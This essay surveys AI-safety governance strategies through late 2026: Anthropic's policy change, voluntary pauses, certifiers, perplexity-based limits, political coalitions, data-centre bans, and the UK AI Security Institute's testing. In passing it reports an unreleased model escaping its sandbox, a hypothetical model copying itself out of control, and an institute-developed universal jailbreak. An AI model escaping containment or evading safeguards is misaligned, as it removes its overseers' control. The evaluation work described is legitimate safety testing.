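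People in the community argued over whether Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, recalled that Anthropic employees had warned him the policy would change as they learned more, but had never suggested that it depended on what rivals did. He considered it a massive change to make an unconditional promise conditional. Holden Karnofsky, the former funder who had courted AI researchers in 2016, was by then at Anthropic and argued for the new version. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Karnofsky thought specific commitments had been a mistake and that public, aspirational goals would work better.

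Anthropic's argument about competitors is strong but not new. Dafoe described the same temptation to skimp on safety in 2018, and a promise to pause is useful only because a company would otherwise be tempted to continue. By its own account, Anthropic had not yet faced a situation where the rule would have required it to stop while others continued. It changed the rule openly and in advance, which is better than breaking it quietly. But officials and employees who had counted on the promise lost it before they could see whether Anthropic would keep it.

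Other companies had promised less to begin with. *Have we already lost?* rates OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies as the next best, but substantially less strict. Many policies never mention withdrawing a model. Elon Musk's xAI had plausibly violated its own policy by early 2026. The author no longer expects unilateral promises to hold.

Some evidence supports Karnofsky's preference. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a non-binding goal to build a method of attacking its own safeguards that would find at least as much as all the outside hackers it pays to look for weaknesses. It gave itself until January 2027 and finished in October 2026. However, the company had chosen a goal it thought it could probably reach, and reaching it did not require holding back a product.

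Companies have also paused training or releases voluntarily. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safeguards could catch up. These decisions support the theory because people inside the companies took the danger seriously enough to accept delays. But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. It can also keep using a model internally while general release is halted, which matters a great deal if the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research.

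Even if every company kept its promises, the safety policies would have another weakness. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the policies concentrate on preventing accidents and include very little about what companies and governments would do together after one. In Mengesha's example, a model copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. The developer, the cloud provider and the government would have to decide how dangerous it was, perhaps in their first conversation on the subject.

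He also cites experiments modeled on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster that strikes if the total falls below a threshold. When players don't know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it and understand the stakes. Each expects the others to hold back and so holds back too. Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests is similar, because a company that can't say whether it has reached a dangerous capability will struggle to get rivals to pay for precautions.

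Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and agencies would file their plans for a set of imagined emergencies. They could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they didn't follow their plans. He notes that Anthropic's policy already contained a condition that depended on rivals, but this condition allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without similar safeguards.

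### Private certifiers under public licence

If companies can rewrite their own rules, one remedy is outside checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a formal version of self-regulation in which private bodies check the companies and the state oversees those bodies.

Under a new law, the government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose to apply to one of these bodies, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. The certifier might ask whether the company secures its training data, monitors how customers use its models and tells the public about the risks. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Companies would remain liable under other laws, such as those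 on civil rights and consumer protection.

The state would license and supervise as many certifiers as it saw fit, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks a single regulator would adapt too slowly. He also wants certifiers to examine the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because rules tied to a particular kind of model go out of date. Several thresholds based on model size had already missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

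A certifier would also solve a legal problem. Competing companies may break antitrust law if they share safety information directly, but a certifier could pass it between them as a third party.

Ball considers international governance poorly suited to the period in which advanced AI arrives, though he does not dismiss it. His own scheme could spread across borders without a treaty. The leading developers sell worldwide, and he expects the practices they adopt to become a benchmark for others. A government could authorise a certifier that already works in another country, or accept its certificates, without the two states having to agree on anything else. The scheme relies on companies wanting legal protection, rather than relying, as a treaty does, on the consent of governments that may see each other as rivals.

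This advantage depends on how much AI companies fear being sued in each country. Protection from lawsuits is a weak incentive where nobody expects to win one, and it would give a Chinese lab no reason to admit an American certifier. Competition among certifiers could also lower standards, since developers have an interest in choosing a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they depend on an alert government, so the scheme still needs officials who understand what they are supervising. And because participation is voluntary, the most reckless company could stay out and risk being sued.

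### Talent, shares and resignations

The theory assumes that safety-minded employees change their companies more than the companies change them. Critics doubt this most about Anthropic. *Have we already lost?* estimates that the company now has a majority of the field's talent. In 2024 it had the largest share of any organisation, but not a majority. The author thinks this concentration could be the right outcome if the plan is for Anthropic to win and then use its lead for safety. It would be a bad outcome if the company is wrong about a key question, or if the pursuit of profit or status distorts its judgement, because few outsiders could correct it. Commenters thought the claim about talent was plausible for technical research but false for policy and public opinion.

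Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and one senior officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must also approve. Outside reviewers will publish comments on some of the reports, but they can't block anything. The policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or who are related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. These rules are sensible, but they probably exclude many of the best-qualified people, because the field is small and close-knit and most of its talent works for one company.

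Financial incentives make the problem worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, his company was winning the race, preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, and concludes that the person leading the race should not police it.

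Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy as its stock market listing approached. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The same month, Williams (2026) extended the criticism to the wider movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He thinks the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and he wants humanists to take the lead instead.

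Some insiders had reached similar conclusions. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

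The companies denied being reckless, though they did not always dismiss the fear behind the charge. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. In reply to Robinson, OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission, and would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He thinks halting development now is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

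Amodei also made a commitment that critics can check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can verify its practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes host government supervisors in a similar way. By November the company had begun working with such evaluators. Their access makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a broken promise, but the company still decides what to promise.

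If everyone took Bengio's advice, the companies would lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision and would probably replace them with people who worry less. That is a good reason for some people to stay, but a weaker one for the community to keep sending most of its best researchers to one company, which dropped its central commitment while employing more of them than anyone else. Some of those employees may have agreed with the change, as Karnofsky did, but it is hard to tell from outside whether their salaries and shares influenced them. Coxon's resignation drew attention, which suggests that insiders can also have influence by leaving.

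### Agreeing on a limit

By autumn 2026, the heads of the leading companies were saying publicly that none of them could slow down alone. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman told staff in September he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

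On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and that no developer cross a limit until it could monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

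Pachocki's measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, which are the usual choice, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. This is equivalent to narrowing the choice of next fragment from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

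Pachocki knew that publishing these figures would help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them anyway and thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures. A limit on computing power alone would miss progress from better algorithms, whereas perplexity captures some of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remarked that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic.

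Anthropic answered within two weeks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but he did not think that loss could serve as the limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss measures only the first stage of training. Afterwards, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If developers capped the first stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss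 of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't equivalent to 0.8 at Anthropic, and outsiders can't check either figure.

This exchange is probably the best evidence so far for the race to the top. One company disclosed a closely guarded figure, an observer compared its rival unfavourably with it, and the rival disclosed its own figure twelve days after the first disclosure. The two companies also seem to agree on the danger. But they shared information about models they had already built, and neither gave up the right to build its next model.

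By early December the companies had agreed on very little about the limits themselves. OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Kaplan did suggest outside checks, including evaluators working inside the labs. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development in January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

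Even a detailed agreement between the two companies might not be enough. Meta, Google, xAI and the Chinese labs could ignore it, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on in private. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination will need government support, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern every relevant developer, perhaps through national regulation. Amodei has therefore started to set out principles for a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Companies can draft such a law and show that parts of it are practical, but a legislature still has to pass it, and some in the industry are funding candidates who oppose regulation.

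## The case for coalitions

The leading AI companies can't turn their own proposals into law. Supporters of coalitions want the AI safety community to find the votes needed to pass laws among groups that already have members, money, and their own complaints about AI.

Joining a coalition requires less agreement than joining a movement. People in a movement share a cause and usually a set of demands, while coalition partners keep their own aims, work together on a particular measure and may oppose each other on the next. When the US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, opponents of the moratorium ranged from Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Rand Paul, according to Gage's guide to AI politics, *The AI Factions*. More than 290 state lawmakers had also objected to preempting state laws.

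Those opponents only had to stop a bill, so they didn't need to agree on what AI laws should contain. Partners who want to pass a bill have to agree on its wording and on what each of them will give up. Most of the arguments about coalitions are about reaching that agreement.

### Who might join

A coalition could draw on widespread discontent with AI. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an NBC survey in which 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% a negative one. But the groups that dislike AI want different things, and some of their demands would do much more than others to prevent a catastrophe.

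| Possible partner | What it wants | How this could lower catastrophic risk | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | Protection from job losses and a say in how employers use AI | Limits on replacing workers reduce the reward for building more capable systems | Compensation could satisfy members without changing what companies build |
| Child-safety groups | Safer chatbots and legal duties on the companies that sell them | A duty to test products could extend to other dangers | Children never meet the models that companies keep for internal use |
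| Artists and writers | Consent and payment for the use of their work in training | Licensing makes training slower and more expensive | Rich companies can buy licences |
| Opponents of data centres | Lower electricity bills and control over local land | Developers have less computing power | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Religious and populist conservatives | Protection for jobs, families and human relationships | Republican votes for federal limits | Many distrust international agreements |
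| National-security officials | Dangerous capabilities kept away from enemies | Better security and compulsory tests | They may want the most powerful systems for their own side |
| Researchers concerned with bias and discrimination | Accountability for harms that AI already does | More outside scrutiny of companies | Some regard talk of extinction as advertising |

Several of these groups are also divided. Unions in the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, while two unions of teachers and professors fund a super PAC that opposes candidates friendly to the AI industry. Actors and screenwriters have a separate dispute over training data. On child safety, Fairplay and Encode want companies to check users' ages, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that this would require people to identify themselves online.

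Coalition partners can also mean different things by the same words. Gage points out that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, bias or harm to children, and that some people on the tech right see it as a cover for companies writing their own rules. "Accountability" means testing models to one group and antitrust cases to another. Partners could therefore sign the same statement and discover only when a bill appears that they had expected different laws.

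Researchers concerned with bias were among the first proposed partners. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay written just after GPT-4's release, argues that they and the safety community disagree about science but have the same political problem. Whether AI is stupid or nearly superintelligent, a few companies can impose its risks on everyone else without asking. Both camps should therefore want to slow research, reduce the hype and subject the companies to more public scrutiny. The essay cites solar geoengineering, the idea of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, as a precedent. Its author worked in that field and credits much smaller coalitions with halting development for at least a decade.

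Geoengineering had hardly any paying customers, though, and so no rich industry to defend it. The aim of reducing hype has also become awkward, because voters who hear from a coalition partner that AI barely works have less reason to believe a warning that it may soon be too powerful to control.

### An alliance with the populist left

The most ambitious proposal, in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), would make AI safety part of a larger fight against corporate power. themayadecline ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes the group as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions, set up to counter more than $100 million from Silicon Valley.

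The argument is that AI companies will resist any rule that seriously reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause in frontier development or a ban on superintelligence, because it will cost them a great deal of money. This includes Anthropic, though themayadecline suspects that its reputation as the responsible company is a "hollow branding exercise". Labour and the populist left have long experience of overcoming corporate resistance. They know how to name an opponent and make ordinary people care about what it is doing to them.

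So a worker who fears losing her job, or a parent who doesn't want chatbots in schools, comes to see the AI companies as the cause. Politicians learn that taking the industry's money will lose them votes. A majority that owes the companies nothing then passes laws the companies dislike, including limits on frontier models. themayadecline expects this to take decades after a first law passes, and counts rules on jobs, schools and health benefits as progress because harms in these areas leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe.

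Guardrails Alliance has tried to create the second step. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group targeted both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety rules.

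The last step of this argument is weak because many rules that reduce profits have nothing to do with safety, even if strong safety rules all reduce profits. A government could tax AI companies heavily, compensate everyone who loses a job and keep chatbots out of every classroom while those companies kept training more dangerous models. Some populists want public ownership of AI, but a publicly owned lab could race just as hard as a private one. Safety advocates would still need to get limits on frontier development into the bill.

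They would have to do this among partners who often doubt that the danger exists. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argues against fellow socialists who call the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that flatters the industry by exaggerating its power. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, prefer that officials use existing laws, and suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are burning through money. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, quoted in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, thinks many people on the left see the tech industry as shallow and thieving, and couldn't keep that picture if they admitted that it had built something world-changing. Ball is no friend of the populist left, but the problem he identifies for this alliance is real, because a partner who thinks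 AI is a bubble has little reason to spend political capital on restraining superintelligence.

The distrust is mutual. Williams has argued that effective altruism is too close to the AI industry to stop it, and even Guardrails Alliance depends partly on donations from the industry's staff. In September its largest donor was an OpenAI employee who had given $200,000, more than a quarter of the $742,000 Gage listed for it.

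In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) proposes a test that could convince progressives the AI safety community is serious. People who believe humanity might die should be willing to accept policies they would otherwise dislike, just as a cancer patient accepts chemotherapy and firefighters knock down part of a building to contain a fire. If advocates won't give up any of their other preferences, he doubts that they believe their own warnings.

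*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It imagines a woman who has found an asteroid heading for Earth. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning might be right, but people would start to wonder how real the asteroid was and treat it as one more political cause.

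Both arguments are about how to look sincere, and they conflict less than they seem to. In a coalition, an advocate can normally vote for a partner's bill in return for help with her own without taking up the partner's cause in public. But themayadecline wants advocates to go further and describe AI safety itself as a fight against corporate power. That is much closer to what the asteroid essay warns against, and harder to undo if Republicans control the government.

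### Friends in both parties

The second design is based on the Senate's rules. A bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so it needs some support from both parties unless one has an unusually large majority. The Public First network, to which Anthropic has given $40 million, therefore backs Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another. Former members of Congress from both parties lead the network. Gage says it believes both parties "have to own the issue".

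A Republican might care about AI out of anger at what technology companies do to families, and a Democrat out of fear for workers. Josh Hawley, a conservative senator, has put the loss of paying jobs at the top of his list of risks, and has worked with the Democrat Mark Warner on legislation to track such losses. In this design, a network helps people like them win elections, then persuades them to sponsor the same frontier rules, even if they dislike each other. Each can explain the rules to their own voters in their own way.

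This is the most direct way to turn a grievance into a federal law, but it requires a bargain, which can drive away other partners. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft that Leicht supported, lost partners this way in 2026. The nearly 300-page draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have traded preemption for strong frontier rules, made those rules easier to enforce, and strengthened the government's AI testing centre.

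According to *The Flood*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group with ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements ignored what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht admits that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more about the next politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with unions or child-safety groups about something else, because that politician now knows that proposing a compromise may bring similar attacks.

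He thinks safety groups expected a better offer as public concern grew, and also had commitments to allies from the moratorium fight who would never accept the trade. The coalition that had blocked the moratorium so effectively was therefore poorly suited to accepting a deal.

The strongest defence of the safety groups is that Democrats will be the ones to regulate technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority against labour and child-safety groups. If so, a deal that labour and child-safety groups hate was never really available. Leicht takes this argument seriously, and his answer is to have many more safety organisations, each able to speak to a different kind of politician. For example, a candidate on the unorthodox right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment.

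AI safety advocates could also make a deal with the technology industry's allies on the right. Leicht observes in *The Devil You Know* that the advocates are probably the least left-wing and most pro-technology of those allies' opponents, although David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, attacked them more than he attacked populists. On most economic questions, the advocates may have more in common with Sacks's side than with their own partners. But a deal would end their alliance with unions and rely on politicians who have mostly opposed regulation.

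### One group, one grievance

Leicht proposed the third design in 2025 as an alternative to a popular AI safety movement. He wanted separate organisations, each speaking for a particular constituency about its own problem with AI. Unions would work on jobs and artists on copyright. His model was Encode, a youth group that backed bills against child sexual abuse material.

He thought such groups would avoid most of the problems he saw in a movement, because each would have a narrow purpose and nobody would identify it mainly with AI safety. The AI safety community has few such groups because, as Leicht recalls in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, its early recruits agreed about AI far more than they disagreed about anything else.

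Campaigns about a grievance can help AI safety indirectly. Young people alarmed by fake sexual images campaign for a law against them. They learn how to pass a bill and get to know legislators, who come to trust them on AI. When a bill on frontier models appears later, they can support it as people who clearly don't represent a technology company.

Encode has nearly completed this path. In an interview with Qureshi, its founder took pride in the frontier AI laws that California and New York have passed. She conceded that their direct effect is modest, since many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. She cares more that states are building the capacity to regulate. This makes sense, because an agency that has learned to read safety plans can take on harder jobs, such as checking whether a company describes its internal models truthfully.

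But Encode is a poor example of a narrow group, because it works on both child safety and frontier models. Its founder described her philosophy for uncertain times as "if you do everything, you will win". Encode probably helped with the frontier laws because some of its staff already cared about catastrophic risk. A group of illustrators or nurses that cared only about its own problem would have no particular reason to support a frontier bill, and might well oppose one that included preemption.

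Safety funders could solve this by paying for narrow groups whose leaders share their larger concern, but those groups would look rather like the manufactured support Leicht warned about, and opponents could say so. The design works best when a constituency has its own reason to want the same rule as safety advocates. For example, unions might also want whistleblower protection, and parents might also want companies to report serious incidents.

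### What a data-centre ban does

Data centres are the easiest grievance to find. In a survey of 1,320 people by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the summer of 2026, 61% of voters opposed having one near their home and 14% supported it. According to Data Center Watch figures cited by Gage, opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That November, voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them.

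If a county refuses a data centre, the developer loses some time and money. Whether frontier AI slows down depends on what the developer does next. Training a model doesn't require a site near its users, so the developer can move the work to any place with enough electricity and a willing council, possibly abroad. A count of blocked projects includes delayed ones and doesn't measure how many developers found another site. A company short of chips can also protect its next training run by giving customers less computing power, though it loses some revenue.

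Suppose, though, that none of that happens. If a developer planned to triple its computing power every year, and bans leave it with a tenth less than planned at every point, it will reach each level of computing power about five weeks late, because growth at this rate takes that long to make up the missing tenth. If bans take away half, the delay is between seven and eight months. If better algorithms also triple what the developer can do with each chip every year, both delays halve, to about two and a half weeks and just under four months.

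People who think safety research is short of time would welcome a delay of a few months, but achieving one would require bans on an enormous scale. Scattered local refusals probably move construction elsewhere more than they slow frontier AI development, and if construction moves abroad, the most dangerous work could be beyond the reach of American inspectors.

The case for bans is stronger when they are used as bargaining power. Gage describes the moratorium campaign as the populists' main source of leverage, because companies that can't build data centres have a reason to accept national rules. Some populists want to apply the same pressure with a "token tax", a levy on the text that models process. Others think it is a mistake to tie AI regulation to the fight over data centres.

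Local opposition to data centres gives bargaining power only to those who can call it off, and only the residents can. They want lower bills and a quiet neighbourhood, and a safety group in Washington can't promise that they will accept a data centre once OpenAI agrees to outside inspections. A company could also end their opposition directly by paying for its own power supply. Congress could override the local bans in exchange for rules on frontier AI, much as the Trahan–Obernolte draft would have overridden state laws. That might be a good trade for safety, but it would use the residents' campaign to get something they hadn't asked for, and they would lose their bans.

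### The dispute over polarisation

All three designs raise the community's old fear that AI safety will become identified with one party. A reader of Transformer complained that strategies borrowed from the left could make the race to build AI a partisan issue, when the populist right could be just as horrified by mass unemployment and extinction if someone described them in its own terms. With a Republican in the White House, losing the right's support could rule out federal action for years.

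Opponents already describe AI safety this way. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, examines a burst of online attacks that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Many of the attacks accused people warning about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist ends. Johnston found industry insiders and political groups promoting the accusation, and reports that it had persuaded several politicians and the White House. He also accepts that well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk.

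The opposite view is that a popular issue can survive having partisan supporters. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that President Trump backed down on tariffs and on the "Minneapolis occupation" while his opponents attacked him fiercely, because both policies were unpopular and the attacks hurt him. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right insulted him and agreed with him in the same post. On this view, embracing a popular cause improves a politician's image without damaging the cause. To move Trump, advocates need to make AI matter more to voters, and many of the people with the largest audiences are partisan.

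garrison wants to fund right-wing groups as well, and expects them to take the money even if the donor also supports the left, as companies' beneficiaries do all the time. The exception would be a donor as notorious as George Soros. That exception could turn out to be a large one, since the backlash Johnston describes consists largely of telling people to follow the money.

These examples show politicians retreating under pressure, but each retreat has other explanations. Tariffs upset investors as well as Democrats, whereas pausing AI development would probably upset investors more than continuing it. garrison admits that it would be extremely hard to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market.

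Experiments on party cues, the signals voters take from politicians, give the pessimists more support. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen had liberals and conservatives judge generous and strict welfare policies. Their opinions depended almost entirely on which policy they believed their party supported, and they denied that this had influenced them. Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012), which used survey experiments from the 2008 presidential election, found that a candidate's support for a policy did little to persuade the candidate's own voters but pushed the other side's voters away. Critics of an alliance with the left worry about this backlash.

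John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) is more encouraging. In its two experiments, people who knew something about a policy were influenced by that knowledge at least as much as by party cues. All three researchers measured voters' attitudes to ordinary policies, so their work doesn't show how a Republican president would treat a popular demand to restrain AI companies.

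So far, not all conservatives have followed the cue. *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026) urged readers of The American Conservative in September 2026 not to let polarisation decide their views. Although Sanders and other prominent figures on the left have campaigned against AI companies, nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose a data centre nearby, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. But people have experience of electricity bills and can picture their own child talking to a chatbot, whereas hardly anyone has a prior opinion about safety cases or limits on AI that does AI research. If Bullock is right, voters will rely most heavily on their party when judging these unfamiliar rules, so partisan backing could cause the parts of a coalition's programme that deal with catastrophe to fail without harming the popular parts.

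## What expert advice has achieved

Governments began hiring AI safety specialists in 2023, so the expert strategy has a longer record than most of its rivals. People who have studied that record disagree about whether advice has changed what governments and companies decide, or has only kept them better informed. "It worked" can mean at least four things, and each is harder to achieve than the one before:

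- **Existence:** a public body or official assessment of AI risk exists.
- **Access:** its experts can examine the most advanced models, preferably before release.
- **Use:** someone changes a safeguard, a warning or a policy because of what the experts found.
- **Sacrifice:** a company or state acts against its own interest because of what they found.

Critics care most about sacrifice, because in a race everyone has an interest in carrying on.

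### How Britain got its institute

Rishi Sunak's government is the defenders' best example. In May 2023 the prime minister met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by asking why they had signed the statement on extinction risk. He invited them to a summit that November and got each of them to let a British task force test their latest models before release, which TIME says no other government had managed.

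The statement was the AI safety community's work, so the meeting shows that the community could put human extinction on a prime minister's agenda. This influence explains less about the institute, because the government had set up the task force a month earlier. According to TIME, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the AI companies and held several government posts, helped design the task force. He had noticed that governments had protocols for talking to each other but none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the task force, had just published a widely read warning about the race to build godlike AI. Ministers gave him the same freedom to make quick decisions that the Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

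The task force began by hiring. An early UK government report on its work quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying that nobody in government could get AI right, and said this had to change if society was to cope with the pace of progress. Some recruits came from the AI safety community. Byline Times (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, who joined the task force, had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that the government did not respond when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. His research centre was one of the government's partners for the summit.

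Meanwhile, in 2023 the government disbanded the expert advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, told The Record that Hogarth's concern with artificial general intelligence was "a misleading framing", because people who accept the idea still have to work out what regulation it requires now. As with Eisenhower and the test ban, a leader's view of the evidence depended partly on which scientists he listened to.

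The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged the summit a brief success that voters were unlikely to notice. This fits the defenders' claim that officials can act on good advice even when few voters care. The same lack of interest meant a later government could leave the new institute without legal powers and lose hardly any votes.

### What the institute can do

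Sunak lost office in 2024, but Labour kept the institute. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, because frontier models bring security risks of their own. But the UK institute still studies whether models behave as intended and whether people could control them if they did not.

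The AI Security Institute has grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than a hundred technical staff. It lists a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, nearly two years' budget at the old rate. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that later copied the idea.

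The institute clearly has access, though companies grant it voluntarily, and there is good evidence that they use its findings. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version held up, so outsiders could not tell how much its advice had changed the product.

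The institute's most impressive work so far is a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his staff had expected the test to last much longer.

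The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models extra access, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. But a public body was able to measure a dangerous ability well enough to get results it did not expect, which few governments could have done in 2023.

The later use of the results is less encouraging for defenders of this approach. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its public release. OpenAI launched the model about a week later and itself rated the model's hacking ability "Critical". On 1 December the institute published its results and said they supported that rating. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. So the findings helped people prepare for a model that was already on sale, and OpenAI had not needed anyone's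 permission to sell it. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute says it expects to test other companies' models in future.

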